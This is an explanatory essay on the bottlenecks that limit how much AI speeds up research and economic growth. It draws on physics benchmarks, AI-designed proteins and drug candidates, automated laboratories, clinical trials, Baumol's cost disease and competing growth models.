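Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divides the obstacles to research into deep thinking, routine work, experiments and data, infrastructure, and verification and regulation. He supposes that AI mainly speeds up the thinking and the routine work. He guesses that these make up about 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so by Amdahl's law AI could speed the field up about 10 times. He guesses 30% for commercial aviation, or a speedup of about 1.4 times, because companies still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. He gives no numbers for drugs or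 materials, and says only that the path from a promising candidate to patients will take years.

Duraisamy presents these as rough illustrations and warns that the obstacles aren't independent. The estimate of 1.35 to 1.6 times for a cancer drug is close to his figure for aviation, but that may be a coincidence, since both depend on assumed shares. Progress in mathematics has probably already exceeded his guess if one counts solved problems, but not if one counts results that people understand.

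### Calculations that no longer wait, and theories that do

Some parts of a field depend on experiments more than others, which an average for the whole field hides. Harris wrote in The Transmitter that AI agents can already draw new conclusions from published neuroscience recordings within minutes, while experiments on animal behaviour still need people to carry them out. The division is even sharper in physics, where some physicists do no experiments.

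*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics, with answers meant to be easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less without AI, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access and able to write programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, got 27. Astra still solved 46 without web access, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature.

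Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions.

The problems were hard, but many required little originality because contributors had changed the conditions of a calculation from one of their recent papers. Solving the new version mostly took care and knowledge. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so a score could shift by a problem or two on another run. Still, calculations like these used to take graduate students weeks, and they no longer slow theoretical physics.

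In the only problem that no agent solved, the agents saw a curve and had to find the equation that produced it. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers face a similar task when they work out the physics behind slightly imprecise data. A single problem with somewhat tricky wording is weak evidence, but it's interesting that the agents failed at going from data to theory.

Before physicists can calculate anything, somebody has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something that can be calculated. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are poor at switching to an easier and equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and they tend to propose new problems about details that people find dull. Agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by the time Chandra and colleagues' paper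 appeared in October 2026. Later that month OpenAI gave a new physics result to David Gross's group to write up, so this may already be changing.

Even if AI agents become good at choosing research questions in physics, they will still need measurements to find out which theory is true. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on 50 end-to-end research problems. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated how often axions of a given mass, which are hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter, would turn into light inside a solid material. Experimenters can use this result to decide what to look for, but they need a detector to find out whether axions exist. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, because an average run with Astra at its highest setting took 1.7 hours and cost $27.

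Theorists can sometimes shorten the detector's run by finding a test in which rival theories differ more. Suppose one theory predicts 100 flashes of light a year and its rival predicts 120. The random variation in a count of 100 is about 10, so after a year the predictions differ by only twice the random variation. Particle physicists usually want a difference of five times, which would take a little over six years. If a theorist, or an AI, could find a different material in which the theories predict 100 and 200, three months would be enough. For some theories no such material exists, or the difference appears only at energies that no accelerator can reach.

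## How far AI can reduce the experiments a field needs

A theorist who finds a material in which two theories predict very different results can save years of detector time, but the detector still has to run. AI can help other fields in the same way, by choosing more informative experiments. It can also predict some results well enough that nobody needs to measure them, or direct robots that run the remaining experiments faster. In Jones's model, predicting a result that well removes the task from S, the share of the budget that stays slow. Better choices and faster robots leave the task in S but get more out of each dollar spent on it.

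### Predicting instead of measuring

AlphaFold is the best example of AI replacing a measurement. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have usually found the shape by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays through it. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *A new golden age of discovery*, an essay from Google DeepMind, that one such experiment can take years and cost about $100,000. AlphaFold's public database offers 200 million predicted shapes for free. Measuring all of them at that price would cost $20 trillion, so most of the predictions replace experiments nobody would have run. AlphaFold has therefore probably saved laboratories far less than that, but it has given them predicted shapes for proteins they would never have studied.

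Google DeepMind could train AlphaFold only because biologists had been depositing measured protein shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 shapes by the time of AlphaFold 2. At $100,000 each, measuring them cost about $17 billion over half a century. Developers can get more from such data by also training on predictions. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins, on the measured shapes and more than 100 million that AlphaFold had predicted. But the predicted shapes can contain only what AlphaFold learned from the measured ones, including any mistakes.

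AI weather forecasting also depends on old measurements. In 2023 Google DeepMind released a system that forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead, faster and more accurately than the usual physics-based simulations. It learned from 39 years of global weather records, and each forecast still starts from the latest readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations. The system replaced a slow calculation but did not reduce the measurements needed, so it is a weaker precedent for biology than it looks.

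Demis Hassabis has named three conditions that make a scientific problem suitable for AI, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) recount in *AI in Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter. There must be too many possible answers to check them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data. Protein folding met all three. Nuclear fusion has little experimental data, but physicists know the equations for plasma, the hot gas inside a reactor, well enough to build a fast simulator. Google DeepMind and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne used one to train an AI system that controls the plasma's shape. Training in simulation is especially useful for fusion because the largest reactor, ITER, has been under construction since 2013 and won't start plasma experiments until the mid-2030s at the earliest.

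Drug research often doesn't meet the third condition. Nobody has equations for how a new compound will affect a patient with a particular cancer, or an archive of records from 170,000 comparable patients to learn from.

Even good predictions often only help scientists decide which experiments to do first. AlphaMissense, another Google DeepMind model, predicts whether changing a single letter of a person's DNA will damage the protein it codes for. Of 71 million possible changes, it rates 57% as probably harmless and 32% as probably harmful, and leaves about 8 million undecided. Laboratory tests often cover only one protein at a time, so geneticists can use these ratings to decide where to look first. Griffin and colleagues expect most simulations in science to guide physical experiments in this way. Developers of protein models have a similar problem when they test the models. OpenAI's *Accelerating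 life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* calls computer-based scores for such models “often of limited value”, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

### Fewer tests for each success

Chemists looking for a small-molecule drug have more than 10^60 possible compounds to choose from, and a protein of 400 amino acids has 20^400 possible sequences. Laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of these. The number of tests they need depends on the hit rate, the share of tests that succeed. If each test succeeds with probability p, a laboratory needs 1/p tests on average to get its first success, which is 100 tests at a hit rate of 1% and 10 at 10%. To be 95% sure of at least one success, it needs 299 tests at 1% and 29 at 10%. In both cases, the higher hit rate removes about nine-tenths of the tests.

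The saving in time can be much smaller. A standard plate for automated tests holds 384 samples, so a laboratory can run 299 tests on one plate as quickly as 29, and the cells take the same number of days to respond. A higher hit rate saves time mainly when tests have to follow one another, or when samples are too expensive or hard to make for the laboratory to run them all at once.

Better predictions can even lead laboratories to run more tests. Suppose a test costs $10,000 and a success is worth $500,000. If 1% of tests succeed, the average test returns $5,000, so companies would not run it. If better predictions raise the success rate to 10%, the average test returns $50,000 and testing becomes profitable. If a success were worth $5 million, testing would already be profitable at 1%, and better predictions would mean a tenth as many tests for each success. *Superhuman science*, a Brookings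 working paper that treats innovation as a search in several stages, similarly finds that AI can raise or lower the demand for later testing, depending on the type of innovation.

### Proteins and drugs that AI proposed

In November 2026, OpenAI published results from using a general-purpose model for this kind of search. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and asked it to design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains that the model designed the shapes by reasoning and writing code, while specialized biology models helped supply the amino-acid sequences and select the candidates. A partner laboratory, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó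 proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). More than half of the hits were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA.

A hit rate of 11% means about nine tests per success, which would have been remarkable for any laboratory a decade ago. But RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had higher hit rates in its original study. The rates aren't exactly comparable, because they depend on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing and on what it counts as binding. Still, GPT-6.2 probably didn't cut the number of tests below what specialized software already allowed. Its advantage is convenience, since researchers can change the task by changing the instructions.

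The model did far better when it started from a protein already known to work. Of 182 redesigns of small antibodies that bind the target IL-4Rα, 128 still attached to it. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarizes a report in Nature, says some scientists suspect that such results partly reproduce the training data. OpenAI points to a new shape for which the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding. That makes simple copying unlikely for this shape, though the model could still be recombining pieces of known proteins.

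Google's Co-Scientist works at an earlier step, choosing which idea to test. Its agents, built on the Gemini models, propose hypotheses, criticize them, compare them in a tournament and revise the winners. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Nature, May 2026), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues had it search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists picked five drugs from its 30 best suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In a harder test, Co-Scientist had to suggest, without expert help, drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease. Experts then picked three drugs from its list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked.

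The table compares these tests with OpenAI's.

| What AI proposed | Tested | Worked | What counted as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2's new minibinders | 322 | 35 (11%) | Attached to the target |
| GPT-6.2's new sequences for three known minibinders | 189 | 109 (58%) | Attached to the target |
| GPT-6.2's redesigned IL-4Rα antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) | Attached to the target |
| Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs, some with earlier evidence | 5 | 3 | Inhibited leukaemia cells |
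| Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs, no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 | Inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist's drugs for liver scarring | 3 | 2 | Reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells |

The tests in the last three rows are too small to give a hit rate, and they drew on lists that experts had already narrowed. The liver test did include a comparison. Google DeepMind (2026) says that Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, also chose two drugs himself, based on their prominence in the research literature. Neither helped, while two of Co-Scientist's three did. But picking three of the five drugs at random would have included both successful ones 30% of the time.

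“Worked” also covers different results. KIRA6 halved the survival of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while it took 180 nanomolar to do the same to a comparison line of cells without leukaemia. A doctor would want that gap, but two of the other three leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 would harm the comparison cells at much lower concentrations than it would need to harm those cancers. The protein results have a similar limit. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* notes that a protein can attach to its target without changing the target's activity.

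Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse and the subject of another 2026 paper in Nature, also plans follow-up experiments and analyses their results. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and suggested helping certain cells in the retina to clear away debris. Researchers tested ten of the molecules it proposed, and Robin's analysis picked out one that helped. It then proposed an experiment to find out why, along with a second set of candidates. The best of these was ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma. Robin needed only a few molecules because it used the results of the first round to choose the second.

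People carried out all of Robin's physical experiments. FutureHouse took two and a half months to go from the idea for Robin to submitting the paper, including building the system. That is fast, though ripasudil had been tested only on cells. Blekhman argues that tools like these can't change much, because if reading the literature and forming hypotheses takes 5% of a project's time, making that work 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total. His arithmetic is right, but his conclusion depends on AI choosing the same experiments that people would. If Robin's choices mean that a laboratory needs two rounds of experiments instead of ten, they also shorten the other 95% of the project.

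### Robots at the bench

Automated laboratories are meant to shorten the experiments themselves, an idea older than language models. *The more you automate, the less you see* describes the "Robot Scientist" of Ross King and colleagues, which in the 2000s could identify the functions of yeast genes by itself. AI systems can now plan more kinds of experiment. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on CRESt, which combines AI models with robots that make and test materials. In three months it explored more than 900 recipes for a fuel-cell catalyst and ran 3,500 electrical tests, or nearly 40 a day. The best recipe gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

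In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots. The model designed batches of chemical mixtures for making a protein without living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and lowered the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method. A person preparing 100 mixtures a day would need about a year to make that many.

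Ginkgo's experiment suited robots particularly well because it used no cells, so nothing had to grow, and a machine could measure the result directly. The gain applied to one protein, which researchers often use as a standard test, and might be smaller for others. When cells do have to grow, robots can speed up the handling but not the growth. If each round of an experiment takes two days of handling and seven days of growth, robots that cut the handling to an hour shorten the round from nine days to about seven, so ten rounds take ten weeks instead of thirteen. Robots could also run many more samples in each round, but that only helps if the researchers have enough good ideas to test.

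AI-aided search lacks cheap, fast testing in many fields. In a draft chapter, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) write that in materials science, AI can quickly propose compounds but the cost of making and measuring them slows testing. They think laboratories need to invest in high-speed automated experiments alongside AI, partly because the results also improve the AI's predictions.

### How later tests absorb the gains

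Agrawal and colleagues' model shows how a better search can leave the number of discoveries unchanged. They divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test and testing it. For a drug, the idea is a family of molecules that might block a harmful protein, and the design is one particular molecule. Productivity is the product of four numbers,

ω = α × β × γ × δ

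Here α (alpha) is how often a team finds a question, β (beta) is how good the team is at finding ideas, γ (gamma) is the hit rate of its designs, and δ (delta) is how many tests each scientist can run in a given time. Jones instead uses γ for the automation share.

Suppose a team has a 50% chance each month of finding a good question and a 20% chance of then finding an idea, so it gets an idea about once every ten months. With a hit rate of 1%, the idea takes 100 tests on average. If each scientist can run ten tests a month, the team needs ten scientists to finish in a month. At a hit rate of 10%, it needs only one. Each scientist is ten times as productive, but the team still makes one discovery every ten months. The field makes more discoveries only if the other nine scientists find questions and ideas of their own.

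Multiplying the four numbers is also generous, because a tenfold gain at any one stage then makes research ten times as productive. Under Jones's average, if a field spends its budget equally on the four stages and θ is −1, the same gain speeds progress up only about 1.5 times. Agrawal and colleagues write that bottlenecks such as experiments and clinical trials may keep overall gains “muted for a long time”, which fits Jones's average better than their own formula. Their formula also treats a single test as decisive, but a drug's first test only shows that a molecule attaches to a protein. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl had already warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024) that the gains from AI might not appear without large investments in testing capacity.

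Companies spend an average of roughly $600 million per approved cancer drug, counting failures, and about $170 million of that goes to laboratory and animal work. If AI made all of that work free, the total would fall by less than 30%. Doubling the share of drugs that pass phase 2 would save about $225 million, or nearly 40%, because companies would need only half as many candidates in the laboratory, phase 1 and phase 2. An AI that doubled this share by recognizing which biological ideas are right would therefore save more than one that made laboratory work free, even if it did not speed up that work.

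### Shortening the trials themselves

Hassabis has said that AI could cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Agrawal and colleagues suggest discounting such forecasts a little, since the heads of AI companies benefit when investors are optimistic. But the optimists have a reasonable answer to the problem of later stages, which is that a very capable AI would change those stages. It could redesign trials, as people have already done by testing several drugs side by side, find earlier signs that a drug works, and learn more from existing data.

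A trial can finish years sooner if it measures an early sign of whether a drug works. Trials of HIV drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood, which changes within weeks, instead of waiting to see who falls ill. AI could search medical records for similar measures in other diseases. But a plausible measure can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that patients given either of two such drugs died more often than those given a placebo. Researchers can trust a substitute measure only after long trials have shown that it tracks what patients care about. Those trials may be worth the wait, since one well-tested measure can shorten the trials of many later drugs.

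Existing data probably contain many discoveries that nobody has noticed. Google DeepMind once had Gemini extract specific facts from the relevant papers in a collection of 200,000 within a day. Co-Scientist's suggestions for treating liver scarring included vorinostat, a drug already approved for a cancer, which Gottweis and colleagues present as an example of a connection between distant fields. Because approved drugs have known safety records, testing them for new uses can skip some of the early work. But the number of such discoveries is limited by what researchers have measured and published. Co-Scientist uses only open-access papers and has little data on failed experiments, so it may suggest ideas that somebody has already tried without success.

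Sceptics answer that drugs fail late because of biology that nobody has measured. For example, the skin-cancer drug binimetinib was the most potent of Co-Scientist's first five suggestions for leukaemia, and halved the survival of some leukaemia cells at only 2 nanomolar. But in an earlier phase 2 trial it had shown little benefit when given alone to patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, because their cancers might respond differently. That is a sensible idea, but cells in a dish can't show whether it is right. Gottweis and colleagues list what such cells leave out, including how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, its effects on other organs, and the tissue around the tumour.

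AI-designed drugs have begun to produce results in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for a fatal lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. In a phase 2 trial published in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo. This is encouraging because patients with the disease normally get steadily worse. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the trial was mainly a test of safety. Overall, drugs from small companies that use AI have so far passed phase 2 at about the same rate as drugs from other companies.

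Those drugs came from older AI systems. More capable systems might choose better targets, but finding out will take years. If a company had started work in November 2026 on a cancer drug based on one of GPT-6.2's designs, and it moved through each stage at the average speed, the drug would reach phase 3 in 2033.

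## Whether fast growth in two fields speeds up the economy

Software makes up around 2% of American GDP, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Pure mathematics makes up far less. Most spending goes on things such as housing, medical care and food, which need buildings, nurses and farms as well as ideas. Even if AI makes programmers and mathematicians far more productive, the effect on the economy depends on how much slower sectors limit overall growth and how much they can use the new software and mathematics.

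### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how spending can shift toward the parts of an economy that improve most slowly, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose factories double their output per worker while each nurse looks after as many patients as before. Factories can now pay more, so hospitals have to raise wages too or lose their staff. Care then becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Because goods are a poor substitute for care, people keep buying care, and it takes up a growing share of their spending.

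The effect can be strong if total output is the harmonic mean of the sectors' outputs, the formula Benjamin Jones uses for research tasks. In an economy with two equally important sectors that each produce 1, total output is 1. If the fast sector becomes 1,000 times as productive and the slow one stays the same, total output rises to 2/(1/1,000 + 1/1), or 1.998, which is not quite double. The fast sector's products become so cheap that the slow sector's share of spending rises from 50% to 99.9%. A second thousandfold improvement would then add only 0.1% to output.

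This example assumes that workers stay in their jobs. If they can move, about 97% of them end up in the slow sector and total output rises nearly 3.8-fold. The most it could rise is 4-fold, which is also the ceiling for a research field that spends half of its budget on slow tasks. The result also depends on how easily the products can replace each other. If total output were the geometric mean of the sectors' outputs (an elasticity of substitution of 1), it would rise about 32-fold even if nobody changed jobs.

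Computers seem to have followed Baumol's pattern. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. The accompanying slides show information technology at roughly 3% to 4.5% of American value added since 1985. Computers spread throughout the economy in that time, but their prices fell so fast that their share of it stayed small.

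### The double bottleneck

Benjamin Jones describes a “double bottleneck” in which slow tasks hold back improvements within each research field, such as better solar cells, drugs or spacecraft. Economic growth then depends on an average of these improvements, in which the slow ones again count most.

The invented theory, mixed and trial fields can illustrate both steps. Suppose each field supplies the improvements for a third of the economy, and productivity in each third grows by 1% a year. For simplicity, the example also assumes that discoveries don't get harder and that total output is again a harmonic mean. AI then becomes ten times as productive at everything it can do, which makes research about 8 times as fast in the theory field, 2.3 times in the mixed field and 1.3 times in the trial field.

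| Part of the economy that depends on | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Share of spending after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory field | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| The mixed field | 1% | 2.3% | 39% |
| The trial field | 1% | 1.3% | 53% |

Growth in the whole economy jumps from 1% to about 3.8% in the first year. After 30 years it has fallen to 2.2%, because by then more than half of all spending goes to the part that improves most slowly. Growth then keeps falling towards 1.3%.

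Jones concludes that AI could speed up the economy tenfold only by overcoming bottlenecks in a large share of research. He sees the same problem in health, where curing one disease adds a limited number of years because people depend on many organs and other diseases remain. But a much smaller acceleration would still be very valuable. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year has transformed living standards since 1870. Another 150 years at that rate would make people about 15 times as well off as today, while 150 years at 2.6% would make them about 50 times as well off.

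### Where the growth models part

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built much of the framework for these arguments in 2019. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in producing goods and ideas, but neither people nor machines get better at a given task. The pace of automation is an assumption rather than a result. Slow tasks can hold growth to an ordinary rate, but if AI takes over all the work of producing goods and ideas, growth can become explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

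Jones and Tonetti drop both simplifications by letting machines improve and letting new ideas determine which tasks are worth automating next. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter than Benjamin Jones's benchmark of 0.5. Using American data since 1950, they estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, and that most growth came from automating more tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth through 2023.

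Jones and Tonetti based these estimates on ChatGPT's answers about how quickly automation had proceeded, a measurement they call "heroic." If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Their simplest calculation bears directly on software. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

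(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of GDP | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All work that a person could do remotely on a computer | 33% | almost 20% | 50% | about 240% |

Infinitely good software would therefore give output a one-time boost about equal to an ordinary year of growth. At σ = 0.5, the gain would roughly double, to 4%, if the programmers found equally useful work elsewhere. But the calculation covers only what software already does, not what better software might do for research in other fields.

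In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Agrawal and colleagues note that output in this model is just 4% above its old trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model accelerates without limit and income becomes infinite around 2060, which is not a literal forecast.

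Even then, the explosion comes only when machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which 5% of tasks always need people, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building. Automating the other 95% raises output by a factor of about 3.6. Growth then slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at the remaining work.

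Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth explodes much faster when sectors are linked. In their model, progress in software makes research in other sectors more productive, and vice versa. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of discoveries to get harder. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. They call the simulation simple, and they calibrated it to recent trends in AI progress, which may not last. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough.

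Jones and Tonetti, like Davidson and colleagues, accept both that bottlenecks matter and that growth could explode. They disagree about how fast the share of tasks that need people shrinks. If machines do their tasks at almost no cost and people get no better at theirs, then at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, each halving of that share raises the economy's maximum output by about 35%. By their estimates, people did 67% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the share has halved about every 40 years, which raises maximum output by less than 1% a year. If AI halved the share every four years, maximum output would rise by more than 7% a year. If growth also made each halving quicker than the last, the growth rate would keep rising.

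Critics of Jones and Tonetti disagree about the source of the dispute. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes it largely to economists' belief in strong bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), argues that the main difference is that automation happens earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, while Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13%. Jones and Tonetti's own scenarios support the second explanation. Both use an elasticity of 0.3 and differ mainly in how fast machines improve, yet one gives 2.5% growth in 2075 and the other gives runaway growth by 2060.

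In software research, the list of tasks that only people can do could plausibly shrink fast, given how quickly Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research grew in 2026. AI is not taking over work in hospitals or on building sites at that pace. Software research might eventually speed itself up without more chips or people, but that alone wouldn't shorten the list for nurses and electricians.

Machines that can do physical work may matter more for the economy than machines that can prove theorems. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines could build more machines, would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not cause it alone.

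The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI than any of these models allow, at most 0.9% more GDP over ten years. Agrawal and colleagues attribute part of the gap to his leaving out AI's effects on science. He left them out because in 2024 he thought large effects were unlikely within a decade. That judgement now looks wrong for mathematics, but his GDP figure could still prove about right.

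### How mathematics and software reach other fields

Whether the economy speeds up therefore depends largely on how much progress in mathematics and software helps other fields. Algorithms spread most easily because copying them takes almost no effort. When a flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror blurred its first images, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms. Bazzichi and colleagues recount that doctors later adopted the same algorithms for early screening and saved many lives. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists improved circuits for chips in production among AI's discoveries, and better chips can help any field that uses computing.

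The best evidence from simulation and instrument control is the AI system that learned to control fusion plasma and GPT-5's work with Ginkgo's robots, though both problems suited AI unusually well.

Pure mathematics has contributed less to the economy so far, because its new algorithms for multiplying matrices and solving 3-SAT have little practical use yet. Mathematics may help the economy soonest through software, since companies could already use AI's proofs that programs have no memory errors.

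The most important route to the wider economy is probably the AI models themselves, since general-purpose models trained on mathematics and code can also design proteins. Falling costs should spread this benefit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. A university laboratory could then afford searches that only AI companies can pay for now. But the newest models may need more computing for each task, and companies may use the extra capacity for their own research.

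Advances from mathematics or software still face bottlenecks in the fields that use them, such as the time patients take to respond to a drug. The examples also don't show how strong the links between fields are on average, because a few famous transfers would happen even if most algorithms never left their own field. Davidson and colleagues' loops depend on that average strength.

Charles Jones warns that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. His example is somebody using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. Fast progress in software could therefore harm an economy that depends on it well before hospitals or builders gain much.

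### What GDP records

Statisticians generally value research that nobody sells at what it cost to carry out, so a proof enters GDP mainly as a mathematician's salary or a computing bill. If AI makes proofs cheaper, the same theorem adds less to GDP. By this method, the ten results that OpenAI published in August would count for little more than their $2,000 in tokens, whatever they turn out to be worth. GDP can also understate the value of free programs, since people can use them for years without paying. But the wave of new apps that hardly anyone installs would add little by any measure.

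Spending on data centres is easier to count, but GDP includes only what a country produces itself. If an American shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, US GDP rises by about $500. An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gives this example in The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). Computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and American companies have much of it made in Asia. Estimates of AI's direct share of US growth in 2025 therefore range from 92% to about zero, depending largely on how economists treat imports.

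Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the US economy without the AI boom. He found in November that the data centre buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment went on imports. Together, the buildout and the accompanying stock market gains raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, the economy would lose roughly as much, and faster than it had gained it. Furman warns that these results come from only one model.

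Those gains come from people spending more, so they don't show whether AI has made anyone better at their job. In the short run, the buildout would raise GDP by about the same amount even if the finished data centres stood empty. The economy also already has full employment and high inflation, so the extra demand pushes up interest rates and discourages investment in housing. Furman deliberately leaves out any rise in productivity, and describes the signs of one as “debatable and not large”.

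Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), judging AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far. Productivity growth has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June, before AI solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems, but later data would hardly change their conclusion, since no industry has had time to use those proofs.

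Even a large effect might be hard to recognize. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long. Charles Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If AI is the next one, it could produce much of the growth of the coming decades while the rate stays at about 2%.
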